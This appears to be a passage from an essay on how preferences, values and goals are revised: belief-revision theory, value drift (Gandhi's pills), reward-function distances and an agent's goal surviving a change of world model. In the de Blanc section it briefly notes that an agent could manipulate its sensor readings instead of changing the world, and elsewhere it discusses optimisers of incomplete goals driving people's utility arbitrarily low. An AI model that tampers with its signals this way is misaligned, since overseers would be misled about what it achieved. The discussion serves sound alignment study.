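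*An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, a later paper by Haret and Wallner, shows why it would be awkward for the woman to accept the tie and call both rankings reasonable. With three charities, 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1 each reverse two pairs, while 3, 2, 1 reverses all three. So the school (charity 2) may go at the top or the bottom, but not in the middle. She can't express that by listing the comparisons she accepts, because the only comparison the two best rankings share is 3 over 1, which also allows the school to go in the middle.

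Haret and Wallner prove that the difficulty affects every measure that meets four conditions, not just counting pairs. The distance between two rankings must be the same in both directions, the names of the options must not matter, only the parts of the rankings that differ may count, and a revision that reverses more pairs than another must count as larger. To get a single answer, they abandon distances and return to priorities.

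### The theory of belief revision behind these methods

Haret and Wallner modelled their postulates on AGM, a theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), so the subject involved rules of conduct from early on. AGM theorists represent a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply. She can add a sentence, remove one, or revise, which means accepting a new sentence and removing whatever contradicts it. She revises by removing the new sentence's opposite and then adding the new sentence.

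Removal is the difficult part, because a belief usually follows from several combinations of other beliefs, and she has to break up all of them. If she keeps as much as she can and then accepts the opposite of the belief she removed, she ends up, bizarrely, with an opinion about everything. The listener who believes that the lecture hall is cool is also committed by logic to "the hall is cool or it is raining in Lima" and to "the hall is cool or it is not raining in Lima". Together these imply that the hall is cool, so if she gives up that belief she must drop one of them, but she can keep the other. When she then accepts that the hall is not cool, she can deduce from the sentence she kept whether it is raining in Lima. The same goes for every other question.

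Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson therefore let her choose several of the largest sets of beliefs she could keep and retain only the beliefs they share, so she deliberately gives up more than consistency requires.

They did include one condition, called recovery, that was meant to limit losses. Someone who removes a belief and then puts it back must regain all the beliefs she had before. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had children. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under recovery she would have to believe in the son and the daughter again, though her only evidence for them was the novel.

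The smallest change also depends on which beliefs a person holds in their own right. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe has independent grounds for his belief about Smith, while Bob holds his only because he expects her to vote with her party. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it. Values can differ in the same way. Two people may both value honesty, one for itself and the other because it makes business easier, and they will disagree about whether to be honest in a business where it doesn't.

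Writers on AGM often say it rests on two maxims, minimal mutilation and giving up the least entrenched beliefs (those with the lowest priority). The philosopher Hans Rott argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that the theory rests on neither, though he admits that he used to recite them too.

He proves that the first maxim gives no guidance if we compare revisions by which beliefs they change. Suppose the listener, who used to think that the hall was cool, learns that it is hot. In one revision she also concludes that the heating is on, and in the other she leaves that open. Although the second looks smaller, each includes a change that the other avoids, so neither is smaller. In the first, she gains the belief "the hall is hot and the heating is on". In the second, she loses "the hall is cool or the heating is on", which she was committed to because she thought the hall was cool, and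 which she keeps in the first. The argument works for any two different ways of accepting something that contradicts an old belief, so every one of them counts as minimal.

A party can illustrate Rott's abstract example against the second maxim. A host is fairly sure that Ben will come and surer that Anna will stay away. Her staying away implies that if Ben comes, Anna won't be there, so he is also surer of this than that Ben will come. He is surest of all that if Anna comes, Ben will too. Then Anna arrives. The host can no longer believe both that Ben will come and that if Ben comes, Anna won't be there. He was less sure of the first, yet in AGM theory he keeps it and gives up the second. This is sensible, because Anna's arrival is a new reason to expect Ben. A defender of the maxim could reply that the belief he gave up also conflicted with an even stronger one, that Ben comes whenever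 Anna does. Rott acknowledges this and allows that someone might find a better wording of the maxim. But then we need to know how a belief connects with all the others to tell whether it will be kept.

Defenders of the maxims can also appeal to theorems like Haret and Wallner's. If every reasonable person revises as though guided by a ranking, perhaps she must be minimising something. Rott replies that when new information contradicts her beliefs, the AGM postulates let her forget everything except that information and what follows from it. Haret and Wallner's postulates are similarly permissive, since the woman with the will satisfies all four if she gives her comparisons equal priority and drops every one in the circle. Another defence, which treats priorities as part of a person's state of belief, has difficulty with repeated revisions. Rott is criticising how these theories are described,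 however, and takes no position on whether people ought to be conservative.

*Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (Schulte, 2001) defines minimal change without measuring the distance between whole theories, because Schulte thought nobody had yet designed a satisfactory measure. He treats losses and additions separately, and calls a revision minimal if no other revision does better on one without doing worse on the other. In his example, a cognitive scientist believes that if SOAR, an early AI system, is not intelligent, then no machine is. She then learns that SOAR is not intelligent. If she keeps her old belief, she loses nothing but must also add the belief that no machine is intelligent. If she drops it, she loses a belief but adds only the news about SOAR. Schulte counts both revisions as minimal, whereas AGM theory requires her to keep the old belief.

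People with moral principles often face this choice when they learn a new fact. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that feels pain may learn that lobsters feel pain. She can keep the principle and accept a new prohibition on eating lobster, or weaken the principle and go on eating it. Either could be the conservative option, depending on whether she is more reluctant to give up old commitments or to take on new ones.

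### From beliefs to preferences

In 1995 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson extended the AGM approach to preferences. He considered how someone might acquire a preference, drop one without adopting its opposite, or add or remove an option. A ranking of a few options avoids Rott's first difficulty, because we can count the pairs of options. According to *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011), a person in Hansson's model chooses the revision that changes the fewest comparisons, although she can first mark some comparisons as the last to change.

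Grüne-Yanoff compared this count of reversed pairs with two measures for preferences represented by numbers. One counts the options whose scores change, and the other adds up the amounts by which they change. Suppose someone gives options A, B, C and D the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1, and then comes to prefer C to A. Moving A to the bottom changes only one score but reverses three pairs. Swapping A and C also reverses three pairs and changes two scores, yet it is one of the smallest revisions by total amount of change. Moving C just above A and moving A just below C are the only revisions that are as small as any by all three measures. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count pairs because he thinks this best reflects the effort of revising.

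He gives three reasons for being conservative about preferences. The first is effort, because a person has to work out what else must change and then live by the result, which can be hard when appetite or addiction pulls the other way. The second is that preferences store the results of past reasoning, which she may have forgotten. The third is that stable preferences support her identity and long-term plans. But only the first clearly supports counting pairs. If the aim is to protect her identity, reversing one preference about her children may be a larger change than reversing fifty about restaurants.

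Grüne-Yanoff also uses restaurants to illustrate a reason that can override conservatism. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have Pakistani chefs and serve similar food, she may have reason to rank the Chinese restaurant above both. He thinks this could justify reversing her whole ranking. But she could put the Chinese restaurant first and still prefer Afghan to Bangladeshi, which reverses only two pairs and is one of the two smallest revisions. The similarity of the restaurants helps her choose between those two revisions but does not require a larger change.

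A preference for small changes can also conflict with other standards of rationality. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026) concerns people who learn something new about how likely events are. If someone has a definite probability for each event, then under suitable conditions the smallest revision of her preferences agrees with Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for learning from evidence. But if she is so unsure that she uses a whole set of probability assignments, updating each by the standard rule may require her to drop preferences that a minimal revision could preserve. According to the article, this is because she may be unsure for different reasons, which can call for different responses.

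### Measuring a change by what it costs

None of these measures reflects how much worse things may turn out if someone acts on her new values. Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week and spends *a* of them with her parents and *b* on music, so *a* + *b* = 10. Her utility function rates how good each possible week is as ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. Her best week has five hours of each and a utility of about 3.22.

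Now suppose the weight she gives to music falls from 1 to 0.9. She will choose about 5.26 hours with her parents and 4.74 hours of music. By her old standard, that is worse than her best week by only about 0.003. If the weight falls to *w*, the loss is

ln [(1 + *w*)² / 4*w*].

The loss is about 0.12 when the weight is 0.5, 1.1 when it is 0.1, and 3.2 when it is 0.01. For weights close to 1 it is roughly (1 − *w*)²/4, so halving a small change in the weight cuts the loss to about a quarter. She starts at a smooth maximum, so a small change in either direction loses very little.

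If she deletes music from her utility function, she will want to spend every hour with her parents. As *b* approaches zero, ln *b* falls without limit, so there is no limit on how much she can lose by her old standard. Yet counting the values whose weight changed would give one in both cases.

The loss is unlimited because the logarithm makes a week with no music infinitely bad. If her utility were the sum of the square roots of *a* and *b*, she would lose about 29 per cent of the best she could have had. A large change in behaviour also does not always mean a large loss. If she valued every hour equally, so that her utility was *a* + *b*, the slightest cut in the weight on music would make her give it up entirely, but she would lose nothing by her old standard.

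The loss also depends on what she is free to choose. If her employer fixes her timetable, her values can change by any amount without changing how she spends her week. So a measure of loss has to cover many possible circumstances, or it will reflect her situation more than her values.

Researchers have studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function gives a number for each step the system takes. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance between reward functions called EPIC. It first removes differences that cannot affect which behaviour is best, such as doubling every reward, or rewarding progress early and subtracting the same amount later. It then measures how closely the two functions correlate, which gives a distance between 0 and 1.

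Gleave and colleagues proved that if two reward functions are a small distance apart, a system that acts optimally for one can lose only a limited amount by the standard of the other. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward function and the true one predicted how well systems trained on the learned function performed, even in unfamiliar environments.

Joar Skalse and colleagues argued in *STARC* (2023) that this guarantee is weaker than it looks. A promise that someone will lose no more than £1,000 is worthless if she never had more than £10 at stake. We want to know what share of her possible gain she might lose. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance does not keep this share small, and that a large one does not mean that a large loss is possible. With the STARC distances, which they proposed instead, a small distance guarantees that the worst possible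 loss is a small share of what was at stake, and a large distance guarantees that a substantial loss can occur.

These distances suit an agent whose values matter only because of how it acts, but they are less suitable for people. A man who keeps his promises out of respect for others and a man who keeps them out of fear may behave alike in every situation, so the distance between their reward functions could be zero. But most of us would think a man who went from one motive to the other had changed his values a great deal. The distances also apply only when both functions describe the same states of the world, so they can't be used directly when an agent replaces its model of the world.

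In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when some values are left out entirely. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the reward function she gives to an AI system includes only *J* of them. Resources are limited, so the system can improve those *J* attributes by taking resources away from the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the exact conditions under which continuing to optimise this incomplete goal will make the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

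The woman who deletes music from her utility function is a simple case, with *L* = 2 and *J* = 1. With *L* = 100 and *J* = 99, the system would have 99 per cent of the person's values, but the outcome could be just as bad. Counting values is therefore a poor way to measure a change in the goal of a powerful optimiser. It is less misleading for people, who rarely pursue anything so single-mindedly. A woman who decided that music had no value would probably still play when her friends asked her to, and might notice after a few months that she missed it.

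Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies, and both have counterparts in the woman's life. One is to base the reward function on the whole state of the world, so that it can, for example, penalise the system for disturbing attributes nobody thought to list. The other is to let the person update the goal over time, as the woman would if she went back to her piano.

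## Many small steps: Gandhi's pills and the red animal

A series of revisions to a goal may end somewhere terrible even if each revision is small by any of these measures. The American blogger Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he is a pacifist and does not want anyone to die. The next offer is a million dollars for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is not going to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives. Gandhi accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

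Suppose each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 points less reluctant to kill. The original Gandhi means to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent. But 95-per-cent Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he would be comfortable with 90. 90-per-cent Gandhi would then be comfortable with 85, and so on. He ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi, although no version of him went further than he found acceptable.

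### How small steps add up

Limiting the size of each step limits the total change only if the number of steps is also limited, or if the steps shrink fast enough. If each pill had half the effect of the one before, Gandhi could take them forever and never lose more than 2 points. If the pills are equally strong, a hundred of them will remove his reluctance completely.

Drift is especially hard to notice when people measure each change by how much they lose from it. Suppose the woman who divides ten free hours a week between her parents and music gives music a weight that falls by 1 per cent every month. By the standard she held at the start of a month, she loses at most 0.000025 from that month's change. Over a hundred months these losses add up to about 0.002. But by then the weight has fallen to 0.37, and by her original standard she is losing 0.24, more than a hundred times as much. She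 doesn't notice because she only compares her week with what she wanted a month ago.

Alexander thinks real slippery slopes resemble the pills when people who change a rule also change their minds about how rules should change. But a slope can exist even if nobody's values change. He imagines a country where 49 per cent of people are atheists who hate religion and the rest belong to fifty-one small faiths. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists lets the government ban them, and then the Sikhs and the Jains, until too few believers are left to defend her. Many small changes, though, don't lead to further ones. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without trouble, perhaps because tradition has made that exception an accepted place to stop. So anyone who opposes a small change because of where it might lead has to show that people who make it will be more willing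 to take the next step, or less able to resist it.

### A promise to stop

Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to commit himself before he takes the first pill. He could swear to take only five. If he didn't trust his own oath, he could hand the things he treasured most to a friend, with instructions to destroy them all if he ever swallowed a sixth. 95-per-cent Gandhi would still want the sixth pill, but it would now cost him too much. (The pills affect only his feelings about killing, so he still cares about his possessions.)

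Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a choice because it stands out. Suppose a man playing a computer game plans to stop at midnight. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, and at 12:10 he will want another ten. He does better to see his choice as between stopping at midnight and playing all night. Midnight makes a good fence because it is a round number, whereas nothing distinguishes 12:10 from 12:20.

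Gandhi might not need an oath if he could predict his later decisions. Suppose every version of him takes as many pills as he can without ending up more than 5 points below where he is now. A Gandhi with 5 points or fewer will go all the way to zero. A Gandhi with 6 points will refuse the next pill, because he knows that at 5 he would go on to zero, a loss of 6. By the same reasoning, he will stop at 12, at 18 and at every other multiple of 6. Starting from 100, he takes four pills and stops at 96, because one more would lead to 90. The stopping places depend on exactly how much loss each Gandhi accepts. If the limit were 4 points, they would be multiples of 5, and he would have to refuse even the first pill. An oath is safer, because without one each Gandhi must know exactly how all the later ones will choose.

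Small errors can also add up in an agent that plans ahead. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied artificial agents that can rewrite themselves. Everitt and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that such an agent will keep its goals if it always chooses the best action, foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its present goals. Tětek and colleagues examined agents that fall slightly short of this. Suppose an agent can gain up to 1 unit of value at each step and counts each step as worth 0.9 times the one before, so that it can expect 10 units at most. If each choice may fall short of the best by 0.01, then after *t* steps the agent may be losing as much as

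0.01 / 0.9^(*t* − 1)

units. This is about 1 unit after 45 steps and all 10 after 67. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A change to its goals that will cost 1 unit 44 steps from now looks like a loss of less than 0.01 today, which is within the permitted error.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong values doesn't deteriorate in this way. If its valuation of each step is wrong by at most 0.01, it never loses more than 0.2 units, because it rejects any change that looks worse by its own values. But for the same reason, it has no motive to correct the mistake. These are worst cases, and the model doesn't include anyone who might correct the agent from outside.

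A strict conservative would refuse the first pill, because no conflict or discovery requires Gandhi to change his values. By swearing to take five, he agrees to sell some of his pacifism for five million dollars. After that, however, his oath is stricter than the maxim of minimal mutilation, because it limits the total change from the values he started with. The maxim considers only the size of each change from the values he has at the time.

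The oath also gives the original Gandhi authority over all the later ones. 95-per-cent Gandhi would like to set his own fence at 90, and only the earlier oath stops him. We side with the original Gandhi because we agree with him about killing. But a young man who despises foreigners could swear never to become much fonder of them and leave his savings with an equally hostile friend as security, and his oath would work just as well. An advance commitment protects whatever values someone has when he makes it, so he needs some other reason to think they deserve protection.

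### The red animal

Gandhi's small steps change too much in total. Small steps can also make a person lose something she has learned. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) retells an example that the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl published in 1997. A woman sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, so she believes it is one. As it comes closer, she sees clearly that it is red. Then an expert examines it and tells her it is not a bird. She should surely still believe that it is red, since the expert said nothing about its colour.

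The original AGM theory tells her what to believe after one piece of news but not how to handle the next. For that she needs a ranking of possible worlds from most to least plausible, and a rule for updating it. In *Sequences of Revisions*, Boutilier (1992) proposed a rule called natural revision, under which she moves the most plausible worlds that fit the news to the top and leaves the others in their old order. He used Quine's phrase "minimal mutilation" for this change to the ranking. He wanted her to keep as many of her conditional beliefs as possible, meaning her beliefs about what is true if something else is.

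Only four worlds matter here, since the animal may or may not be a bird and may or may not be red.

1. At first she believes only that it is a bird. The two bird worlds tie for first place, and the two non-bird worlds tie below them.
2. She sees that it is red. The best world that fits this is the red bird, so she moves it to the top. The bird of another colour comes next, and the two non-bird worlds are still tied at the bottom.
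3. She learns that it is not a bird. The best worlds that fit this are the two non-bird worlds, so she moves both to the top. One is red and the other is not, so she no longer has any belief about the colour.

She has lost the belief because she preserved so much of her old ranking. Before she saw the colour, she thought that if the animal was not a bird, it might or might not be red. Natural revision left that opinion unchanged even when she saw that the animal was red.

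*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) defines lexicographic revision as ranking every world that fits the news above every world that does not, while keeping the order within each group. When the woman sees that the animal is red, she ranks both red worlds above the other two. When she then learns that it is not a bird, the red non-bird comes first, so she still believes that the animal is red. Booth and Meyer propose a compromise called restrained revision. After moving the best worlds that fit the news to the top, she also breaks any ties among the rest in favor of worlds that fit the news.

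| Method | Ranking after she sees red | Pairs changed | Colour, once she learns it is not a bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | red bird > other bird > red non-bird = other non-bird | 1 | unknown |
| Restrained | red bird > other bird > red non-bird > other non-bird | 2 | red |
| Lexicographic | red bird > red non-bird > other bird > other non-bird | 3 | red |

Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, shows precisely how natural revision is minimal. For each new ranking, we list the pairs of worlds whose relative ranking has changed. One new ranking is closer to the old one than another is if its list is only part of the other's. Liberatore proves that no ranking on which the woman believes the news is closer than the one natural revision gives her. In the example, natural revision changes only one pair, the two birds, while the other methods change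 that pair and more. But when the expert rules out birds, that pair no longer matters, and it was the only pair whose ranking had changed to reflect the news about the colour.

Completely unrelated news can displace an earlier lesson. Sven Ove Hansson gave an example in his review of *Iterated revision and minimal change of conditional beliefs* (1996), Boutilier's later paper on the method. Someone believes only that Bob is not a Scotsman. She learns that there is life on Mars, then learns that Bob is a Scotsman, and stops believing in life on Mars. Hansson added that this depends on how she ranked the worlds at the start. Similarly, if the woman had always thought that an animal of this kind was probably red if it wasn't a bird, she would have gone on believing it was red, but not because of her own observation.

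### When the larger change is wrong

Liberatore thinks natural revision is right in some cases. In his story, Bruno loses his cat at a railway station and believes it is out in the street. He sees something move under a pickup truck and takes it to be a cat. Then a station employee phones to say that his cat is indoors. Bruno should now be less sure of what he saw, because he took it for a cat only because his own was missing. Natural revision gives this result. But if he had heard meowing under the truck, he should still believe that he heard it, and natural revision would make him give that up too. The sequence of news has the same form in both cases, so no method that uses only the ranking and the news can be right in both. Bruno also has to know whether what he learned depended on his other beliefs at the time.

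Larger changes have their own counterexamples. Booth and Meyer imagine a visitor to a wildlife park who sees a creature that is clearly red but too far away to identify. A local man tells him that if it is red, it is a bird. When it comes closer, the visitor can see that it is not a bird. He should trust his eyes about the colour and conclude that the local man was wrong. Under lexicographic revision he must conclude that the creature is not red, because he heard the local man's rule more recently. Restrained revision gives the right answer here, but Darwiche and Pearl had a counterexample to the principle that distinguishes it. Suppose we believe that either John or Mary committed a murder, but not both. We then get persuasive evidence against John, followed by persuasive evidence against Mary. On that principle we must conclude that Mary did it alone, whereas Darwiche and Pearl thought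 we should conclude that they both did it.

### The same loss in a ranking of values

A made-up example shows how this can happen with values. A cook ranks four suppers by how good she thinks it would be to serve them. She prefers meat to eggs and has never thought about how farmers treat their animals, so humane and factory-farmed meat tie for first, and humane and factory-farmed eggs tie for last. Then she visits a factory farm and decides that the best supper must be humane. The smallest change is to put humane meat above factory-farmed meat, and since she always serves meat, she doesn't think about eggs. A year later she decides it is wrong to eat meat. If she again moves only the best suppers that fit her new view, the two egg suppers go to the top together, and she is now indifferent to whether the hens live in cages.

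She would have kept the lesson if, after her visit, she had ranked both humane suppers above both of the others. But that would have put humane eggs above factory-farmed meat, and perhaps she did not care about the animals that much. She could have kept the lesson just by ranking humane eggs above factory-farmed eggs and humane meat above factory-farmed meat, as in restrained revision. What she learned also matters, as with Bruno's cat. If she preferred humane meat only because it tasted better, she had no reason to apply the preference to eggs.

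Making the smallest change to a ranking can therefore discard what someone learned earlier, because a ranking shows what she prefers but not why. People can avoid this loss by revising their reasons. If the cook had concluded that it is bad to keep animals in misery, that conclusion would have applied to hens as soon as she thought of them. But people often change only the choice in front of them, and then their reasons may not affect choices they have not yet faced.

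### Replacing every plank

Gandhi and the cook both compare each change only with the values they had just before it. Neurath's sailors can work the same way, and he allowed them to replace the whole ship. Whether they end up with a better ship or a wreck must therefore depend on something other than the size of the steps.

A complete replacement may be acceptable if there was a good reason for each change. Gandhi had none, since a million dollars is a reason to swallow a pill but not a reason to think killing less bad. The cook did have one, because she learned how the animals lived. But a series of apparently good reasons can lead somewhere alarming. In *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* (2013), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines his own moral improvement. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more. Armstrong 2 does value them more and wants to go further, so he makes himself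 perfectly altruistic towards humans and more altruistic towards animals. Armstrong 3 then wonders why he should value humans above animals at all. Each has a reason for the next step, but the real Armstrong sees no reason to trust where the series will end.

One reader of Armstrong's post imagined showing the series of steps to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it, and the person has no answer. Another reader replied that it must be the first step, because getting several steps right without knowing what you were doing would be a remarkable coincidence. That conclusion is hasty, because people can recognise a faulty value without knowing what their values should finally be, just as sailors can recognise a rotten plank without knowing what the finished ship will look like.

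Another test is whether the person approves of the changes when she looks back. People who have lost a childhood prejudice are usually glad of it. But the murderous Gandhi is content too, because the pills that removed his reluctance to kill also removed his objection to losing it. We could refuse to count approval that the change itself produced, but that would also exclude approval produced by education. A more promising test is whether she can point to something her earlier self had missed. The cook can, because her earlier self had never seen a factory farm, but Gandhi can't. If only new facts count, though, this test rules out improvements that come from wider sympathy, which Blackburn thought were often the real improvements.

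We could instead ask whether the person at the start would have approved of the values they ended up with. Gandhi would not have, even though each version of him approved of the next, so this test rules out a slide that approval at each step would allow. But it would also let the young man who despises foreigners veto his own improvement. And it is often impossible to apply because, as Neurath warned, nobody on the boat can foresee how the rebuilding will end.

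Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a very advanced AI, coherent extrapolated volition, is partly an attempt to stop people from rejecting changes to their values out of ignorance. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and had better self-control, to the extent that most of them would agree. The young man would then judge with full knowledge of the foreigners he despises. But Armstrong was attacking this proposal. To find out what someone would want after so much reflection, the AI has to follow him through a series of changes like those Armstrong describes, and a mistake at any of them may affect all the rest.

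The pills pass only the test of looking back, so a person who insisted on all three tests would reject them. But she would also keep any prejudice that she would not now agree to lose. A less rigid precaution is to write down the reason for each change and compare one's values with those of ten years ago as well as those of last month. The cook's notes from the farm would have reminded her of the hens. Notes could not have made Gandhi stop, but at 90 per cent he could have read that he had meant to stop at 95 and had received only money since then.

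## A corridor that turns out to be longer: carrying a goal into a new model of the world

Gandhi's pills changed how much he minded killing, but not what he understood killing to be. A different problem arises when an agent still wants the same thing but its best model of the world no longer contains it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world.

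Programmers might build an agent that believes in classical physics and tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not mention atoms at all. The agent may predict the world better than before, but it can't tell which states of the world are good. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), connect this problem to the fact that the world is bigger than any agent in it, so agents have to use high-level models of things like tables and chairs, and these models don't perfectly match more detailed ones.

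Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which it will keep receiving whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and an agent might learn to manipulate the readings instead of making the changes they stand for. He preferred to keep the goal about the world and translate it into the new model.

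### Matching the two models

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so its utility function gives the four cells the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells.

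De Blanc thought the agent should clearly go to the new right end. He said it could arguably stop one cell short, because the corridor is longer than it expected, but any other answer seemed wrong to him.

Reverse Bayesianism, which Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013, is a conservative rule from economics for people who become aware of new possibilities. They keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, as *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a key axiom behind the rule is that their preferences about risk stay the same. But someone can follow this rule only if she knows which possibilities are the old ones, and the agent in the corridor doesn't. The agent should stop at cell 4 if the extra cell lies beyond the old right end, but go to cell 5 if it lies somewhere in the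 middle.

De Blanc's method settles this by comparing how the two models work. The agent looks for a map, φ, that matches each new cell with one or more old cells and gives each match a probability. It also looks for a second map from old cells to new ones, which de Blanc called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. It chooses the maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible, an idea computer scientists call bisimulation. For instance, the agent could predict a step left in the new corridor by translating its position into the old model, taking the step there and translating the result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction as closely as possible. The same should hold in the other direction, and after translation the models should also agree about what the agent will see.

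To measure disagreement, de Blanc used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution departs from another. If *P* is the true distribution and *Q* is an approximation, the divergence is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) ln [*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)],

where the sum covers every outcome *i* that *P* allows. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if *Q* rules out something that *P* allows. The order matters. If a coin is fair and someone thinks it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.51. If it really does land heads 90 per cent of the time and she thinks it is fair, the divergence is about 0.37.

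Let *T* stand for a model's predictions about where an action leads and *A* for its predictions about what the agent will see, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The agent minimises

Σ [D(*T*₁ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀φ) + D(*T*₀ ‖ φ*T*₁φ⁻¹)] + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹),

where the sum covers the two actions, and each D adds up the divergences for all the cells. (The formula printed in de Blanc's paper combines the observation terms in a way that the sizes of the matrices do not allow. This version follows his description in words.) In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why he had chosen a measure that isn't symmetrical. The asymmetry does not favour either model, because he added up both directions, and the total would be the same if the old and new models changed places.

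Once the agent has φ, it can compute the utility of each new cell as the average utility of the old cells that match it, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc looked for the best maps by hill climbing, which starts from random maps and makes small improvements until no more are possible. The search can end with different maps depending on where it starts, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table shows the matches he found and the new utilities for an agent that wants the right end and for one that wants the second cell.

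| New cell | Matching old cells | Utility if the agent wanted old cell 4 | Utility if it wanted old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

So the agent that wanted the right end goes to the new right end, as de Blanc thought it should. The agent's observations ensure this. If φ matched new cell 4 with the old right end, the old model would predict with certainty that the agent sees the right end there. The agent doesn't see it there, so the divergence would be infinite.

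The agent splits the middle cell for a similar reason. Suppose φ matched it only with old cell 2. In the old model, a step left from there leads to the left end, which translates back as the new left end. But in the new corridor, a step left from the middle leads to new cell 2, so the translated prediction would rule out what really happens. Splitting the middle cell gives the correct result a probability of about 0.35.

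De Blanc observed that translating a position into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but by his own figures the new middle cell has only a 0.28 probability of coming back as itself, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

### If the agent had wanted the second cell

The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can recognise it by sight. If the agent had wanted to stand in cell 2 of the old model, its utilities of 0, 1, 0, 0 would have become 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 in the new one.

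Whether this is faithful depends on why the agent valued cell 2. If it wanted to be one step from the left end, only new cell 2 meets the goal, and the middle cell should be worth nothing. If it wanted to be two steps from the right end, it should now go to the middle cell, which the method rates at about half the value of cell 2. Both descriptions fitted the same cell in the shorter corridor, so the agent never had to choose between them, and its utility function, like the cook's ranking of suppers, doesn't include the reasons for its preferences.

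The 0.503 came from a search for the maps that best predict what the agent will see and where its steps will lead, and it has nothing to do with what the agent wanted. Using it as a utility treats a degree of resemblance as a degree of value, and in that sense it is an artefact. A utility of about a half would be a reasonable compromise if the agent had evidence that the middle cell was as likely as not to be what it wanted.

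This does no harm while the agent can move freely, because new cell 2 is still the best place to be. It can matter when the agent has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose it is in the middle cell, beside a trapdoor that leads to cell 2 half the time and to one of the ends otherwise. Staying is worth 0.503 and the trapdoor is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. But the corridor looks the same from either end, so de Blanc's solution has a mirror image that fits the models equally well, with 0.503 and 0.496 swapped. If the search had happened to find that solution, the agent would value the middle cell at 0.496 and use the trapdoor.

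### What the method preserves

De Blanc's method is a form of minimal mutilation, since it relates the two models in the way that least disturbs their predictions. One of his requirements was that if the models are nearly identical in structure, φ should be nearly a one-to-one match. But the agent chooses φ without consulting its utility function, so the cells it wants to be in count no more than the others. An agent that wants to be in cell 2 and one that wants to be in cell 4 will therefore use the same φ, although only the first has a reason to care how the middle cell is divided.

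The method also ignores distinctions that don't affect prediction. Suppose an agent wants to stand on a Roman mosaic, and its new model distinguishes real mosaics from modern copies that look and behave identically. The agent has no reason to match the real ones more closely with the mosaics in its old model, so it will value the copies just as much. A tourist might be happy with that, but an archaeologist would think the agent was no longer pursuing its original goal.

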